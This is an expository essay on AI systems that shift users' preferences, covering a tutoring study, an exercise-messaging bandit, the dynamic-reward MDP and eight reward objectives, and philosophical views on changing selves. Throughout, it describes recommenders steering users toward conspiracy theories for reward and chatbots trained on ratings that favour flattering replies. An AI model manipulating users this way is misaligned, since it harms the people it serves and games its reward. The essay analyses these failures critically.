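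In a written exam without devices, the students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the students with the adaptive sequence spent more time and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so they can't be sure it caused the gain. More time on the platform went with more learning here, so a rise in engagement is not in itself a sign of hooking.

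The program in this system receives a reward of 1 when a problem's difficulty matches the level the designers consider right for the student's current skill, and loses 0.25 for each level it is off. The reward does not include engagement or exam results. The program plans ten problems ahead. If it knew every student's skill exactly, it could receive the full reward on every problem whether or not anyone improved. The designers judged that learning is good and that matching difficulty to skill is the way to bring it about.

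Health apps change people on purpose too. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, tested a program that chose daily messages encouraging Fitbit users to walk. Each action paired one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, with one of two times of day. The reward was the change in a person's steps from their usual level over the next 24 hours. This makes the program a contextual bandit, which is not rewarded for building a habit that lasts beyond the next day.

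The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 people to this program, random messages, messages based on a survey, or no messages, and analysed the 7,711 who met the step limit and had enough data. After a month, the program had increased daily steps by 296 more than no messages had, from a starting average of about 5,600, and by over 200 more than either other kind of message. After two months, its lead over no messages was 210 steps and its leads over the other messages were no longer statistically significant, so its modest influence may have been fading.

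The participants had volunteered, but someone resting on the sofa may still resent a message prompting them to walk, then be glad of it after the walk. A model of influence needs a way to record both opinions.

### A model with more than one reward function

Carroll and colleagues do this with the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), the model behind their theorem on long horizons. To the states and actions of an ordinary MDP it adds:

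- a set Θ of cognitive states the person could be in, where each θ covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that covers the next version of the person as well as the next state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

An ordinary MDP gives each step one score, whereas in a DR-MDP every version of the person can score every step, including steps that happen while they are a different version. For example, a sober person can have a firm opinion on whether a friend should give them their car keys later, when they are drunk.

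A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every version the person could become. If such a policy exists, it is the obvious choice. Otherwise, someone has to decide which version's standards to use.

The main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, a recommender either leaves him alone or shows him a conspiracy theory. A theory turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob score the recommender's actions as follows:

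| | Leave Bob alone | Show a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the recommender never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to believe them. Altered Bob always wants to see them, even when he has returned to his old outlook. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

If the recommender adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the first theory scores −100, because original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100. After two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three steps it is 100, compared with 30, so influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step on. Original Bob would have scored the same three theories at −300 in total.

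Carroll and colleagues tell a second story, with exactly the same numbers, that makes it less obvious that the recommender should respect original Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her tired. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energetic Diana wants them even for the times when she is tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would say it should respect her wish to be left in peace. But her problem and Bob's are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and scores must treat them alike. Designers who want Diana nudged and Bob left alone have to bring in something else, such as the view that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not.

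### Adding preferences to the state

One objection is that this problem is less unusual than it sounds. A state can include anything relevant, so it could include θ. A single reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′), would then be enough, and standard reinforcement learning would apply.

Carroll and colleagues agree about the mathematics and prove that once designers have chosen a score for every complete history, they can convert any DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP. They only need to keep the whole history in the state, set the reward to zero until the end, and give the chosen score as the final reward.

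However, the designers still have to choose how to score each history. If Bob sees three theories, the total reward could be 100 (Bob judges each step at the time), −300 (original Bob judges every step) or 300 (altered Bob judges every step). Each choice gives a valid MDP, and under the second the best policy is to leave Bob alone. Including Bob's outlook in the state lets the recommender predict his reactions, but doesn't determine which of the three totals it should maximise.

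People who add preferences to the state tend to score each step by the preferences the user holds at that step. The hook example also did this by valuing a hooked user's clicks the same as a casual user's, although the mathematics did not require it.

### Eight objectives and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the scores. Let r_t(θ) be the score that version θ of the person gives to what happens at step t. There are H steps, starting at t = 0. The person is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end.

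*Real-time reward* is the usual objective of reinforcement learning recommenders:

maximise E[r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₁) + … + r_(H−1)(θ_(H−1))].

The rationale for this objective is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Bob's case shows that this can reward a change he would have rejected. The objective can even go against a preference that all versions of a person share. Suppose a person's original version scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced version scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. But over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favours influence because the influenced version gives higher scores to both actions.

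Adding scores from different versions of Bob assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which philosophers and economists dispute. A defender of adding them might say that if original Bob minded enough, he would have scored the theories low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But altered Bob could raise his scores in reply, and so on without end.

*Final reward* uses hindsight:

maximise E[r₀(θ_H) + r₁(θ_H) + … + r_(H−1)(θ_H)].

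People often understand their lives better afterwards, but this objective lets the system change the person who will evaluate its actions. With Bob, influence is optimal even with only one step, because the theory turns him into someone who scores the influence at 100, whereas leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

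*Initial reward* goes to the other extreme:

maximise E[r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₀) + … + r_(H−1)(θ₀)].

Carroll and colleagues use the example of a reluctant poet to show that this can still favour influencing the person, even though a change in the person's preferences can no longer change the scores. They adapt the example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their poet, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't writing, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it and scores each step at −10.

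Under initial reward, the assistant gets Derek writing and never stops encouraging him. Living the life that his earlier self ranked highest makes him averse to it, so the assistant can't give him that life without causing the aversion, even though it gains nothing from the aversion itself. The same could happen under Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks, because the items that score best may still change the user.

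Initial reward can also lock in a user's preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will pull him back if he drifts away from them. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because he will ask for more theories if he still believes them.

*Natural-shift reward* tries to avoid lock-in by following the person as they would have developed without the system:

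maximise E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × r_t(θ)].

This objective weights each version's scores by how likely the person was to be that version at that time without the system's influence. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so only ambitious Derek's scores count, and the assistant again pushes him into poetry. The objective also leaves out the judgement of anyone the system has helped to mature. If a tutor led a student to love mathematics, the lessons would be scored as the student would have judged them without that teaching.

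*Constrained real-time reward* forbids influence outright. It maximises the same sum as real-time reward, but only over policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction).

If the system can't affect who the person becomes, it seems safe to let the person judge each moment as it comes. This condition protects Bob and Derek, but it also stops the trainer from ever making Diana energetic. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets the condition is to do nothing.

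*Myopic reward* considers one step at a time:

at each step t, choose the action that maximises E[r_t(θ_t)].

A myopic system can't plan to change a user for the sake of later reward, but it still chooses clickbait. Myopia also doesn't protect someone who has already changed, because each new theory immediately scores 100 with the altered Bob.

*Privileged reward* lets the designers name one version of the person, θ*, as the right judge:

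maximise E[r₀(θ*) + r₁(θ*) + … + r_(H−1)(θ*)].

Letting designers choose which version's evaluation counts works well if they choose well. But to protect Bob and motivate Diana, a designer must favour Bob's original version and Diana's changed version, and a general-purpose assistant will meet too many such cases for anyone to settle by hand. If the designer chooses ambitious Derek's evaluation, the objective even favours steering him away from being ambitious.

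The last objective looks for *unambiguously desirable* influence. A policy qualifies only if every version θ that the person could become scores it at least as high as inaction:

E[Σ_t r_t(θ) | policy] ≥ E[Σ_t r_t(θ) | inaction], for every θ in Θ.

Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the user without making it worse for another. The paper's example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

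The weakness is that every possible version of the person has a veto. Tired Diana objects to nudges, so the trainer stays silent. The more ways a person could change, the more versions have a veto, and some of them may hold views nobody would respect.

Here is what each objective recommends when Bob, Diana and Derek all start as their original versions and there are at least three steps:

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
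|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show theories | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | Show theories | Nudge | Encourage, but stop at the last step |
| Initial | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged (original version) | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
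| Unambiguously desirable | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row, as the mathematics requires. The result for Derek under final reward is especially odd. The assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the whole miserable period at the end.

The examples are tiny and assume that designers know every version's scores and how people change. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real service. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

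### Philosophers on choosing for changing selves

Philosophers had argued about such choices long before anyone wrote them as MDPs. Parfit pointed out that some desires are not conditional on our continuing to have them. A young person may want to be a poet whether or not they still want it later, unlike someone who wants to swim this afternoon only if they still feel like it then. In another of his examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes the document revocable only with his wife's consent and asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to.

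His case makes initial preferences seem worth protecting. But people also outgrow foolish ideals, and a rule that always favoured their younger selves' preferences would hold them to those ideals too.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that a person should compromise between the values of their past, present and future selves by weighting them. The result depends on the weights. With Bob's scores, if original Bob's judgement has weight w and altered Bob's has 1 − w, each step is worth 100 − 200w if the recommender shows a theory and 110w − 100 if it doesn't. The recommender leaves him alone only if w is above about 0.65. Diana's trainer nudges her only if tired Diana's weight is below that same figure. Anyone who averages therefore still needs a reason to weight the two cases differently, and a common scale for the scores. Weights that depend on how long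 each self lasts create another problem, because a system could gain by producing more of the selves that are easy to please.

One might instead ask which choice the person will endorse afterwards. Krister Bykvist, in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. Later endorsement rules out both of that person's options. It rules out neither of Bob's, because he approves of the outcome either way.

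In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them before they have a child, and that the experience may change what they care about. So they can't simply use their present values to compare life with and without a child, though they can decide whether they want to find out what parenthood is like. Critics reply that other parents' reports are useful evidence. Even so, the argument gives a reason to leave the decision to the person rather than to a system that predicts they will be satisfied.

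Tutoring fits best with Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which is about people who try to acquire values they do not fully have yet. A student may take a music course hoping to love music that now bores them. The student has chosen the direction of change, though only their later self will see its full worth. Bob, by contrast, never set out to become a conspiracy theorist. But a company could advertise a habit-forming app as self-improvement, so signing up doesn't prove that the change is the one the person hoped for.

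### Reflective goals and impulses

Another popular answer is to put the person's considered goals ahead of their impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling would have been fine if the bowl had held salad. The researchers model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

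In the model, the user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, but costs time that is worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which carries on with probability p. If a visit is worthwhile at all, its expected value to the reflective self is

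(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and its expected length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. A platform could lengthen visits by making its content more tempting or by making it interesting for longer:

| | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| More tempting (p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.84) | 7.3 | 2.17 |

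The platform observes the same rise in engagement in both cases. If it raised p to 0.75, visits would have negative value for the user, who would quit after a period in which every measure of engagement had been improving. The platform's only goal in this model is to please its users, so the harm comes from mistaking behaviour for preference rather than from greed.

This is the privileged reward objective with the reflective self as judge, and it has the same weakness. Derek's wish to be a poet is a considered ambition, but acting on it makes him miserable. Tired Diana may just need a rest. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn that not everything that appeals to impulse makes people worse off.

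A stronger version of the view would consult the person as they would be if fully informed, calm and impartial. Philosophers call such a person an *ideal observer*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly proposed acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can question such a person. Designers can't infer that person's preferences from ordinary behaviour either, because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

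Kanwal and Tran propose a more practical requirement, that people endorse changes in their preferences on reflection. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and a change may suit one while damaging another. They also observe that societies already shape preferences deliberately. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Few people think these campaigns should stop because a smoker currently wants to smoke.

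But a system may influence the reflection too. Altered Bob could think hard about his life and conclude that he is grateful to have learned the truth. Even a neutral survey can affect the answers through its wording, since people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Endorsement is therefore better evidence when the system being evaluated doesn't control what people see while they decide.

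Users might also enforce their reflective goals themselves, by refusing content that tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays. The algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and recommends whatever brings the most engagement.

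Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but also loves a distracting singer. Starting on the singer leads to ten tracks on average, and starting on calm music leads to four. If the user always accepts both, the algorithm will recommend the singer. For an algorithm that has correctly identified what kind of user it is serving, calm music becomes the better choice only if the user accepts the singer less than 40 per cent of the time. The user loses some enjoyment with each refusal.

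Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the horizon they need can be long. Other users end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. A mildly inconvenient signal, such as an extra click to say "I don't want this", can shorten the required horizon considerably, because users can then express a preference without giving up the item. The model assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so such a button would help someone defend the goals they already have, but it could also help altered Bob ask for more conspiracy theories.
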